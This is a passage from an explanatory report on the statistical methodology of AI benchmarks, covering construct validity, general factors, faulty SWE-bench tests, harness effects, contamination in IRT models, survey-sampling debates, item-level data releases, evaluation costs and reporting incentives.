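| Conceptualization | Performance on the task in general, such as image classification | The benchmark captures the essential parts of the task, and the scoring rule reflects success at it |
| Decision | What to do with the system | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects |

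Standard errors and confidence intervals apply to the first step, and they cover only some of its conditions. A hierarchical model can help with the second step if it includes several benchmarks. The third step depends mostly on argument about what the task involves.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the steps to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to track progress in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, systems did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also changed little on other image collections. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence of which system is better, but not of how accurate a system will be on other images.

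Rankings of LLMs may not be as robust as ImageNet rankings. ImageNet came with a standard set of training images, whereas LLM developers choose their own training data. If a developer's data happens to include a benchmark's questions, its model will score higher on that benchmark but may not improve on others.

Claims about reasoning or morality also require a theory of what those words mean. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a measurement valid. On the causal account, reasoning must exist as a property of the system, and differences in it must cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, the evaluator must have enough evidence for the intended interpretation and use of the score. On the nomological account, reasoning is defined by its place in a network that includes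 the tasks that involve it and the other capabilities that should accompany it.

Freiesleben favours the third for LLMs. It yields testable predictions without requiring proof that an LLM contains a thing called reasoning. Evaluators would draw up the network before writing the items, which reduces the risk of leaving out part of the capability. For example, a reasoning benchmark consisting only of number sequences would omit logical deduction and planning, and no analysis of the sequence results could reveal the omission.

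### What a general factor stands for

Researchers often look for such relations with principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between systems. Even if this first component explains most of the variance, it may not measure general intelligence.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the first component on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It explained 92% of the variance among systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when LLMs trained to reason at length arrived. Reynolds cites this drop as a warning that a structure found in one generation of systems may not hold in the next.

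The warning is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it. The first figure comes from eight systems and the second from four, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second factor statistically. Even if four systems had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average. When Krakauer added systems one by one to a single pool, the first component stayed above 90%.

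That high figure is also hard to interpret. Recent systems do better than early ones on nearly every task, so a pool of both will show a strong general factor whatever the cause. On five benchmarks, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

A general factor can also be a proxy for model size. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a set of cognitive tasks to 54 LLMs. The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside an LLM. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component explained 27% of the variance.

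Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, includes LLM size in the statistical model instead. In this model, size influences capabilities, which influence scores with some measurement error. On data from a large public leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that had mostly tracked size. It was also better at predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fit than a method based on scaling laws, which relate LLM performance to size. Accurate prediction on new benchmarks is better evidence of a real capability than a large first component.

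Sometimes the first component adds almost nothing to the ordinary score, the share of tasks solved. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the two had a correlation of 0.999 on SWE-bench Verified. On BigCodeBench, another coding benchmark, only the first two components were reproducible across different subsets of systems.

### Sound studies that don't join up

Even if a benchmark measures what it is named for, a buyer or regulator usually wants to know what will happen when people use the system. Conclusions about that often combine several studies. Reynolds argues that even when two inferences are each well supported, a conclusion that combines them may not be.

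In one of Reynolds's invented examples, an LLM correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a search-based legal tool. Both results are correct, but a fifth of the final memos could still leave out a decisive case. The first study supplied the texts, so it never tested search, and the second counted only fabrications. Multiplying 90% by 99% would therefore not produce a meaningful figure.

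Studies can fail to combine even when they cover the same systems, requests and outcomes. Suppose a strong and a weak system each draft 100 memos, and reviewers catch 90% of all the defective drafts:

| | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Predicted final defects | Actual final defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Weak system | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 |

The prediction applies the overall catch rate of 90% to both systems. But the weak system invents citations that any reviewer notices, while the strong one leaves out cases, which are easy to miss unless the reviewer searches for them. The prediction therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order. It would be valid only if, once we know whether a draft is defective, knowing the benchmark score does not help predict whether review will succeed.

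A buyer can avoid a long chain of inferences by testing the system directly in its intended setting. In Reynolds's worked example, a law firm samples 200 requests of one type and finds one defective memo after review. The 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% the firm will accept. This result supports using that version of the tool for that type of request, but it doesn't show that the underlying LLM is good at legal reasoning. A different request type or a new version would need a new test.

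### Broken tests and two harnesses

A system that scores 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a 95% interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that systems often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so broken tests could cause a much larger error than the interval's margin of 3.5 points.

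If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the expected one, a flawless programmer who didn't know the expected solutions would score only about 84%. A system could do better by reproducing details of those solutions. OpenAI's audit also found that some of the problems were in leading systems' training data, so a higher score near the top of the leaderboard may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI found broken tests in SWE-bench Pro as well, so moving to another benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

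A harness can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

Both scores can be accurate. The standard harness is better for comparing LLMs, because all of them get the same tools. The other harness better shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with software built for it. More trials on either harness would narrow the interval around its score, but the 37-point gap would remain.

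### What a better model can fix

An evaluator can answer many of these objections by adding the missing factor to the statistical model. Wording, settings and harness can each have a term, as in Jo and Wilson's extended equation. Hardy and colleagues did this for harnesses, and Land and Bikel's method can flag faulty items. An evaluator with only a percentage score has no comparable way to detect that something is wrong.

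These terms need data, though, and estimates from earlier harnesses may not predict the effect of the next one. If we treat the two ARC-AGI-3 scores as pass rates, they differ by 6.4 in log-odds. Hardy and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.79 between harnesses, which implies that two harnesses typically differ by only about 1.1. An evaluator who had tested only the standard harness and relied on that estimate would have considered a score of 99.9% on another harness practically impossible.

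Some errors leave no trace in the fit at all. Suppose a system has seen a benchmark's questions in training, and this adds 0.5 to its log-odds of passing every item. Under the one-parameter IRT model,

P(pass) = logistic(ability + 0.5 − difficulty)

A contaminated system with an ability of 1 then has the same chance of passing each item as a clean system with an ability of 1.5. The model fits both equally well, so the evaluator can't use the results to tell them apart.

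Contamination is easier to detect if it affects only some items and a few systems, because those systems then pass items that others of similar ability fail. But if all the strongest systems have seen the same items, those items can appear in an IRT analysis to be especially good at identifying strong systems. An evaluator who builds a short test from the most discriminating items would then select the contaminated ones. Testing the systems on questions written after their training is a better check than reanalyzing the old results.

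A missing capability is just as hard to detect, because the benchmark contains no results on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict the lives of 15-year-olds from survey data on more than 4,200 families, and all did poorly. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found influences that the survey had not recorded. One child had better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which no model fitted to the survey could have revealed.

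Even tests that agree with each other in the expected way can be misleading. In a 2026 study cited by Reynolds, Jung and colleagues gave LLMs questionnaires designed to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. The scores were moderately reliable, and systems that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, as psychological theory predicts. But systems that scored higher on sexism or racism tended to show less of it in matching practical tasks.

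## What is the case for keeping simple scores?

Anyone can calculate and check an average, while a statistical model can fit the results well and still mislead. Defenders of simple scores also argue that an average is enough for most decisions people make with benchmarks.

### Averages for quick comparisons

A team building an AI system may test dozens of versions in a week, so it needs a score that everyone calculates in the same way and understands at once. Jo and Wilson's *Position* discusses the view that benchmarks are therefore engineering tools, and that simple, standard scores help many groups make progress together. On this view, a benchmark is acceptable even if nobody can say exactly what it measures, as long as its scores agree with later performance or with developers' intuition.

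For a team's own use, the case for simple scores is mostly right. When every version of a system attempts every item, averages and item response theory (IRT) usually give much the same ranking, so using IRT would change few decisions.

Jo and Wilson reply that a team using an average is still making assumptions about which differences are meaningful and which are noise. Ignoring the noise can mislead a team even inside a company. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions on the 200 invented programming problems and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' results are as closely correlated as A's and B's were, the winner will score about 3.7 points above the average of the 20 by luck alone. A paired standard error, which takes one line of code, would show the team that a gap of this size could be luck. The engineering argument therefore justifies not fitting a regression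 after every test, but it doesn't justify leaving out error bars.

The problem gets worse when others reuse the score. If the company announces that its new version gained 3.7 points, buyers won't know about the other 19 versions and may take the gain as progress.

### Predicting results in use

A buyer may care only whether a system will make expensive mistakes, not whether it has an ability called reasoning. In the second view that Jo and Wilson discuss, benchmarks should predict deployment failures, safety incidents or user satisfaction. If a plain average predicts these as well as an IRT ability estimate does, the estimate is unnecessary.

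Jo and Wilson agree that performance in use should be the final test, but say that an explicit model makes it clearer what a score is predicting. In practice, outcomes are also scarce. Suppose user satisfaction ratings for five systems correlate at 0.8 with benchmark scores. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the benchmark might predict satisfaction almost perfectly or not at all. The claim that a score predicts results in use is itself a statistical inference and needs its own error bar. For catastrophic failures there may be no outcomes yet, so the evaluator has to extrapolate with a model.

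Predictive accuracy is still a fair way to choose between simple and modelled scores, and so far neither is consistently more accurate. Hardy and colleagues found an uncertain advantage for modelled rankings, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage for IRT-based tests that shrank as the tests grew longer.

### Rankings that hold when scores don't

Moritz Hardt makes a different argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article introducing his 2025 book of the same name. Machine-learning researchers broke the statistical rules for decades. Statisticians advised them to lock test sets away, but researchers put the test sets on the internet and competed over them for years. The scores did not carry over to new datasets, even similar ones, but the rankings did. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific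 product of benchmarks.

The evidence predates 2025 and comes from image recognition. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, scores fell but the systems ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a 2019 study in which 16 ImageNet systems kept nearly the same order on other image tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran the toughest test. They built *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka count six designs in the comparison, and the probability of six items matching a given order by chance is 1 in 720.

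But these designs had very different scores. In 2012, the winning system on ImageNet beat its competitors by about 11 points on a test set of roughly 100,000 images, 100 for each of 1,000 classes. The standard error of a score on that many images is at most 0.16 points. A one-point lead on 200 programming problems is only about a third of its standard error. The ImageNet results show that large differences carry over to new data, but they are much weaker evidence about small ones.

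Hardt doesn't claim that the rankings of LLMs are equally stable, partly because LLMs have been trained on different data before they are tested. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, but outside evaluators often can't do this with commercial models.

The other reason is that LLM leaderboards combine many tasks, and adding weak systems can then change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks systems by their average position on three tasks. With only A and B in the contest, A comes first on two tasks and leads. Then two weaker systems, C and D, join:

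| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A's answers nor B's have changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this, because A's and B's averages don't depend on C and D. However, the tasks with the widest spread of scores would then influence the order most.

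A perfectly stable ranking can show a developer which of two designs is better, but not whether the better one has crossed a limit, which a safety evaluator needs to know.

### How many positions can the data separate?

Leaderboards usually give each system a single position, as if the order were certain. Neuhof and Benjamini replace this with a confidence interval for the rank. They test every pair of systems in both directions. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. Among 15 systems, one that is significantly worse than three others and significantly better than nine could rank anywhere from fourth to sixth.

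With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini correct for this with Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the clearest difference and then relaxes it step by step. How strict the correction must be depends on how the reader will use the intervals. A marginal interval has a 95% chance of containing one system's true rank, which is enough for someone who chose that system in advance. Someone who asks about the winner after seeing the leaderboard needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all being correct.

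For 15 systems, a marginal interval accounts for one system's 14 comparisons in each direction, while simultaneous intervals account for all 210. With simultaneous intervals, the clearest difference therefore has to be about 3.5 standard errors instead of 2.9. On the invented programming benchmark, that would raise the smallest detectable lead from about 8.5 points to about 10.

On the MMLU exam, Neuhof and Benjamini could separate all 15 LLMs when they treated each result as its own unit, but not all of them when they used the 57 subjects as units. Their intervals were marginal, so simultaneous intervals would separate even fewer positions in the ranking.

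Some of the differences are also too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only leads of more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used.

The strength of the evidence varies by subject. The LLMs formed several distinct groups in clinical knowledge but were nearly indistinguishable in virology. On 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 LLMs could have been in the top three. Results on those subjects therefore provide little evidence about which LLM is best, and a buyer interested in one of them shouldn't rely on the overall ranking.

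Hardt's argument supports publishing rankings only when they come with uncertainty intervals, and calculating those intervals requires inference. That inference doesn't require a full model, though, since paired tests are enough when every system has answered the same questions.

### A dispute among survey statisticians

Another objection is that model-based estimates inherit the faults of their models. Survey statisticians have argued about this for decades. In design-based inference, they sample people or businesses at random with known probabilities, and the error bars are justified by that random selection alone. The error bars in model-dependent inference rest instead on assumptions about the population, such as how a company's sales rise with its size.

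Random sampling became the standard after 1934, when Jerzy Neyman showed that non-random samples from the Italian census gave poor estimates for many variables (Valliant, 2025). Later statisticians revived model-dependent methods, and Hansen, Madow and Tepping responded in 1983 with a simulation. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) describes how they used a slightly wrong model and a sampling scheme common in business surveys. With samples of 100, the model's 95% intervals contained the true average only about 70% of the time. Rao warns that routine checks can easily miss such errors.

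A larger sample can make the intervals miss the true average more often. If a constant bias caused the whole shortfall, it would be about 1.4 standard errors. With 400 businesses the standard error would halve, so the same bias would be 2.9 standard errors, and the intervals would contain the true average only about 18% of the time.

In the same simulation, model-assisted intervals had 94.4% coverage. A model-assisted method uses a model to predict the whole population and then corrects the prediction with the errors it made on the random sample. Suppose a system attempts a random 200 of a benchmark's 5,000 items, and an IRT model predicts that it would pass 78% of the 5,000. If it does 3 points better on the 200 than the model predicted, the corrected estimate is 81%. With a good model the errors are small and the interval is narrow. With a bad one the interval is wider, but it still has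 roughly the right coverage if the sample is large enough. (The correction for AI judges in Arawjo's package works in the same way.)

Advocates of model-based inference have good replies. One of the first came from Roderick Little, who argued in 1983 that statisticians should use only models that account for the sampling scheme. In Hansen, Madow and Tepping's example, a model that gives each group of businesses its own average produces the traditional estimate.

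A later defence, *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm for sample survey inference*, argues that design-based methods often rely on hidden models too, that they fail in small samples, and that they have no method of their own for handling missing data. The article recommends Bayesian models that include the groups and clusters in the sample, with priors that give good coverage over repeated samples. AI evaluators can check coverage with simulations like those of Bowyer and colleagues.

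Both sides now use models for some purposes. According to Rao, models do little to improve estimates for a whole population but can improve estimates for small areas with few respondents. Similarly, partial pooling of AI results has the most effect on topics with few items.

### Why hand-picked items are different

Design-based inference works only if every member of the population has a known chance of selection greater than zero, because the estimate weights each sampled unit by one divided by that chance. When a team writes 200 programming problems by hand, nobody knows these chances. A problem the team would never have thought of has a chance of zero, and no weighting can make up for that. Hansen, Madow and Tepping's result therefore doesn't show that evaluators should keep the plain average for such a benchmark.

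The interval of 74.5% to 85.5% for 160 passes out of 200 also depends on a model if someone reads it as a claim about programming problems in general, because it then assumes that the problems behave like random draws. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test this assumption directly. Jo and Wilson accept it for the choice of questions but not for their wording.

In *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, Valliant (2022) recalls that Hansen's biggest fear about models was that people would stop using random sampling, which most benchmark developers have never used.

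A non-random sample can still work if analysts know how it relates to the population. Valliant's example is a monthly US natural gas survey of about 220 large companies, which produce at least 85% of the gas in the lower 48 states. Even if the estimate for the other companies were 20% off, the total would be at most about 3% off. Benchmark authors can't say what share of all programming work their problems cover.

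Evaluators do control some random draws, however. The system's randomness comes from a random number generator, so intervals for accuracy on the benchmark are justified if the trials are independent. An evaluator can also draw a random subset of a large benchmark, or a random sample of the requests that users have sent. In these cases a plain average needs no assumptions about the items, and a statistical model is worth using only if it gives narrower intervals without losing coverage.

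### Choosing the answer by choosing the model

A statistical model also gives analysts more ways to reach the answer they want. Suppose a system passes 20 of 100 items on a dangerous-capability test, and a regulator will restrict it if there is at least a 10% probability that its true pass rate exceeds 25%. With a uniform prior, that probability is about 14%. But the developer points out that earlier versions passed about 10% of such items, and proposes a prior equivalent to 20 imaginary items, 2 of them passed. Both priors are defensible, but with the developer's prior the same test results give a probability of about 4%, so the regulator does not restrict the system.

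Fitting a curve gives analysts similar freedom, as METR's time horizons show. Simple averages also depend on which prompts, harness and benchmarks someone chooses, but a statistical model adds further choices that are harder for outsiders to see.

One remedy is to choose the analysis before seeing the results. The regulator in the example could require the developer to name its prior before the test. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend using knowledge of the field to set, in advance, the smallest lead that matters. Analysts who want to choose it from the results should do so on one part of the data and test on another. They can also split the permitted error rate between choosing and testing. When Neuhof and Benjamini removed the 27 uninformative subjects, they used 30% of their 5% error rate to choose which subjects to drop and the other 70% for the final ranking.

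Analysts can't anticipate everything when they prespecify an analysis. The tasks in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, for example, were unexpectedly hard. In such cases, analysts can label a second analysis as exploratory and choose its model by how well it predicts withheld results.

Sensitivity analysis helps when several models are reasonable. The analyst repeats the calculation with each one and reports how much the answer changes. In the regulator's case, the report would give both 14% and 4%, and readers would see that the decision depends on how relevant the earlier versions are. Engineers can investigate that by studying the systems, but more argument about priors won't settle it. Jo and Wilson likewise ask evaluators to explain such differences as well as report them. The evaluator may choose the alternatives selectively, so they should include at least one model that the evaluator's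 critics would choose.

The easiest safeguard is to publish the plain average and the number of items beside every modelled estimate. In the earlier example of partial pooling, a reader who sees only the modelled 70% can't tell that it is based mostly on the system's results on other topics. With "2 of 5 items passed" next to it, the reader can decide whether to trust the model or ask for more items on that topic.

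## What stands in the way of adoption?

### Totals without item-level data

Evaluators often publish only a total, which is enough to calculate an error bar but too little for most other methods. In an invented example, system A passes 160 of 200 programming problems and system B passes 154. A paired comparison depends on which problems each system passed. Given only the totals, the systems could have different results on as few as 6 problems or as many as 86. The 95% interval for A's lead would be 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points with 6 such problems, and −6.1 to 12.1 with 86.

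A mixed model needs the result of every trial, with labels for the item, its group and the settings. Item response theory (IRT) needs results from many systems on the same items, so even complete records from one company aren't enough.

Every evaluation produces item-level records, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the total score. Han Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should publish these records by default, in a shared format that includes the items, test conditions, answers and scores.

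The researchers illustrate what a total score hides with bAbI Task 15, a set of puzzles meant to test deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by the pattern of systems' results, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All the items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" formed another. Scores therefore partly reflect which animals a system tends to name.

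The researchers built OpenEval to show that such releases are feasible. It contains more than 10.7 million answers by 444 systems to over 160,000 items. Each dataset covers 11 to 252 systems, so some have enough systems for IRT and others have too few for stable estimates.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers more systems in less detail. By May 2026 it held over 200,000 results for 22,235 systems on 2,273 benchmarks. The number of systems is probably too high, because the list of the most-tested ones has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Each result is a total, and contributors don't have to attach item-level data. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers.

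Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results, so much of the information a mixed model would use is missing. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, which controls how random a system's answers are.

### Publishing results but not questions

If evaluators publish their items, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. METR, for example, has kept about 85% of its tasks private.

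Han Jiang and colleagues reply that openness can also help, because developers can remove known benchmark items from their training data and outsiders can check item-level results for signs of contamination. The first benefit depends on developers wanting to remove the items. They also suggest holding back some items, limiting access to registered researchers, or publishing after a delay, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work.

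Most of the statistical methods don't need the questions, which reduces the conflict. An evaluator can run paired tests, mixed models and IRT on a table of passes and failures with an anonymous number and a group label for each item. Land and Bikel note that their method for finding faulty items also needs only each system's result on each item. Publishing the systems' answers is riskier, since an answer marked correct can reveal the key. But outsiders who have only the table can't read a suspicious question to see what is wrong with it, and they couldn't have explained the groups in bAbI.

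Evaluators may also object to the extra work of converting, checking and uploading their results, though they don't have to rerun any tests. Every Eval Ever has automatic converters for HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, three widely used evaluation programs. Maintaining a shared repository is a larger job, and Han Jiang and colleagues say it needs sustained funding.

### The price of a trial

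AI agents may take many steps to complete a task, and evaluators pay for each one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials of nine LLMs on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per trial. All the logs were published.

Ndzomga (2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. On a 50-task version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the median cost was $3.26 per task, or $163 for one trial of every task. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the LLM and harness.

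These prices limit how small a lead an evaluator can detect. If results vary as much as in the comparison of A and B, 50 tasks give 80% power to detect only leads of about 16 points or more. Detecting a 3-point lead would require about 1,475 tasks, while the full SWE-bench Verified has 500. Running that many would cost $4,800 per system at the median price and $47,000 at the highest.

Most of the leaderboard's results come from a single trial per task, so nobody can separate an agent's randomness from differences between tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight trials per task would raise the $40,000 bill to about $320,000. With the variances of the invented benchmark, eight trials on each of 50 tasks would reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 3.5 to 1.2 points, but that of generalized accuracy only from 5.7 to 4.6,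 because the number of tasks would stay the same.

Evaluators can also save money by dropping tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the rankings. This method needs item-level data from earlier agents and enough tasks of medium difficulty, but only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, qualified.

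Hugging Face's article also argues that evaluators waste money by repeating each other's tests. It claims that reusing expensive results once would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. The article gives no calculation for this, and three of its four authors also work on Every Eval Ever. Sharing results saves money when several groups study the same version of a system, but a new version still needs new trials.

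### New items or more trials?

As the invented benchmark showed, an evaluator who wants to estimate generalized accuracy and has plenty of existing tasks should run each trial on a different task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this rule for automatically generated versions of coding tasks. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) recounts that researchers who evaluate search engines had earlier found, similarly, that covering more search topics at a fixed cost can improve comparisons.

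The gain can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added items until all 200 were in use and then put the remaining budget into new prompt wordings.

The rule changes when new items are expensive. If the evaluator has to pay for both items and trials, the best number of trials per item is

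√[(cost of a new item / cost of a trial) × (within-item variance / between-item variance)]

Suppose writing and checking a task costs $100 and a trial costs $3.26. With the invented benchmark's variances of 0.06 within items and 0.10 between them, the best number is about four. A budget of $10,000 would then buy any of these designs:

| Trials per task | Tasks | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
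|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 88 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 75 | 3.8 points |

If the evaluator plans to test 20 systems on the same tasks, writing each task costs only $5 per system, so one trial per task is best again.

An evaluator who wants only the accuracy on one existing benchmark should cover every item before repeating any. But it can be best to use fewer items and repeat each one more often when part of the noise shrinks with the square of the number of repeats, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows for a measure of AI judges.

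Some questions can be answered only with repeated trials. Hugging Face's article cites an agent benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single trial to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on less than 2% of tasks. It must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, which matters to a company that wants to automate one of them.

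Safety evaluators may care more about finding serious failures than about average performance. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes choosing which scenario to test next based on earlier results and the harm a failure would cause. This could find more of the serious failures for the same money, but if the method favours scenarios where failures are likely, the share of failed trials would overstate the ordinary failure rate.

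### Software and the skills it assumes

An evaluator can calculate a standard error with one line of code, but fitting a mixed or IRT model takes several decisions. The evaluator has to choose which groups need their own effects and what distribution those effects follow, then check that the software has found a stable solution. The evaluator also has to put the results in more familiar terms, because most readers don't know what an effect of 0.8 in log-odds means.

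Land and Bikel's search for faulty items shows how much work fitting a large model can take. Their IRT model had about 80,000 parameters, and the software could stop at a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For one mislabelled item, an ordinary fit suggested that very strong systems would match the answer key 73% of the time. Starting the same fit from different values gave the opposite pattern, with stronger systems less likely to match the key.

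To prevent such problems, Land and Bikel set limits on the item parameters and fitted the model in stages. An evaluator who ran the standard fit once might never have noticed these problems.

The packages evalstats and evalci automate the simpler methods. HiBayES, from Luettgau and colleagues, fits hierarchical models to results from Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. It includes ready-made models and recommended checks and plots, and it stores the data, code and fitted models so that others can repeat the analysis.

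HiBayES still requires the evaluator to propose the statistical models, so it is most useful to an organization that runs the same kind of evaluation many times. A statistician can design the analysis once, and colleagues can reuse it. A small team without a statistician is better off with the simpler packages, which cover most comparisons of two systems on the same items.

### Incentives: evidence and conjecture

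A company launching a system usually wants a table in which its own column has the most bold numbers. If two equally good systems take ten benchmarks, each will lead on about five by chance, so both companies could announce several wins. If a company printed only statistically significant leads in bold, it would expect one false win in every four such tables, but it would give up claims that its competitors could still make.

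Reporting intervals would remove some claimed leads, as it did for a third of the gaps between neighbouring systems in the comparison reported in *evalci*. Companies may leave intervals out to protect their claims, but they may also be following custom, or lack the time or skills to do more.

Evaluation results also often leave out details of how the evaluation was done. In Every Eval Ever, 98% of results don't identify the service or provider through which the evaluator ran the system. Most of these results come from research papers, so commercial motives are probably not the whole explanation.

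Hugging Face's article argues that leaderboards encourage waste when they rank systems by accuracy and ignore cost. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. This difference is a good reason to publish costs, as Kapoor and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that anyone spent more to climb a leaderboard.

Other claims about incentives are opinions. Batzner and colleagues say that everyone needs shared evaluation data but no single organization has enough reason to build the infrastructure. They offer co-authorship to major contributors, which may attract academics more than companies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, calls the challenge "not technical but cultural" and blames a preference for speed over rigour. This explanation is plausible for error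 bars and paired tests, which are well understood and take little extra work. It is less convincing for agents, because the same chapter lists unsolved technical problems, such as deciding what counts as an "item" when an agent works through many steps.

Researchers could test the strategic explanation by checking whether developers publish intervals more often when their lead is statistically significant. If developers omit intervals equally often whether or not the lead is significant, habit or cost would be a better explanation.

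### Systems and benchmarks that keep changing

Repeated trials are useful only if they test the same system. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace an LLM with another version under the same name without notice. Services that resell access, such as OpenRouter, could also provide differently compressed versions under one name. An evaluator who combines trials from March and June may therefore be averaging two systems, and a statistical model with one effect for "the system" would treat the change as noise.

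Harnesses change too. When OpenAI removed an option from the programming interface for two of its LLMs, several harnesses stopped working. Scores can also differ widely between harnesses. Batzner and colleagues cite scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same LLM, LLaMA 65B, on the MMLU exam.

Batzner and colleagues also ran three LLMs on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with published item-level records. On one benchmark, a change in data-processing software had caused the same instructions to select different examples. On another, the published record for one LLM contained only empty answers, all scored zero. Item-level data revealed these problems, but they warn that such records can't always show the cause.

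Another obstacle is that by the time enough systems have taken a benchmark to calibrate it with item response theory (IRT), the newest systems may pass most of its items. When Han Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro using 72 systems released after June 2024, a substantial share of the items were already very easy for those systems.

The difficulty estimates barely changed when the researchers left out any one developer's systems. This suggests that no single developer determined the results, but it doesn't show that the estimates will hold for the next generation of systems.

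New agents can also arrive quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, started with 50 agents in October 2025 and gained 51 more in three and a half months, including 17 types of harness absent from the original group. On several benchmarks, Ndzomga used earlier agents' results to choose subsets of tasks, then tested how well those subsets predicted later agents' rankings and scores on the full benchmarks. With the best selection method, the predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full-benchmark rankings, but the predicted scores explained only 71% of the variance. Calibrations based on earlier agents are therefore safer for choosing between new agents than for deciding whether one has crossed a limit.

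### Readers who need one number

A buyer who has to choose one system may have little use for 18 ability scores, each with an interval. The Stanford chapter lists explaining such profiles to non-experts as an open problem. A single number is easier to use, but someone has to decide how much each ability counts toward it.

Suppose system A scores 80% on programming and 60% on law, while system B scores 65% and 72%. With equal weights, A leads by 70% to 68.5%. If law counts twice as much as programming, B leads by 69.7% to 66.7%. More trials would make all four scores more precise but wouldn't determine the right weights, which depend on what the buyer will use the system for. A leaderboard can let readers set the weights themselves, but this helps only those who already know what they want the system to do.

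## Has evaluation practice changed?

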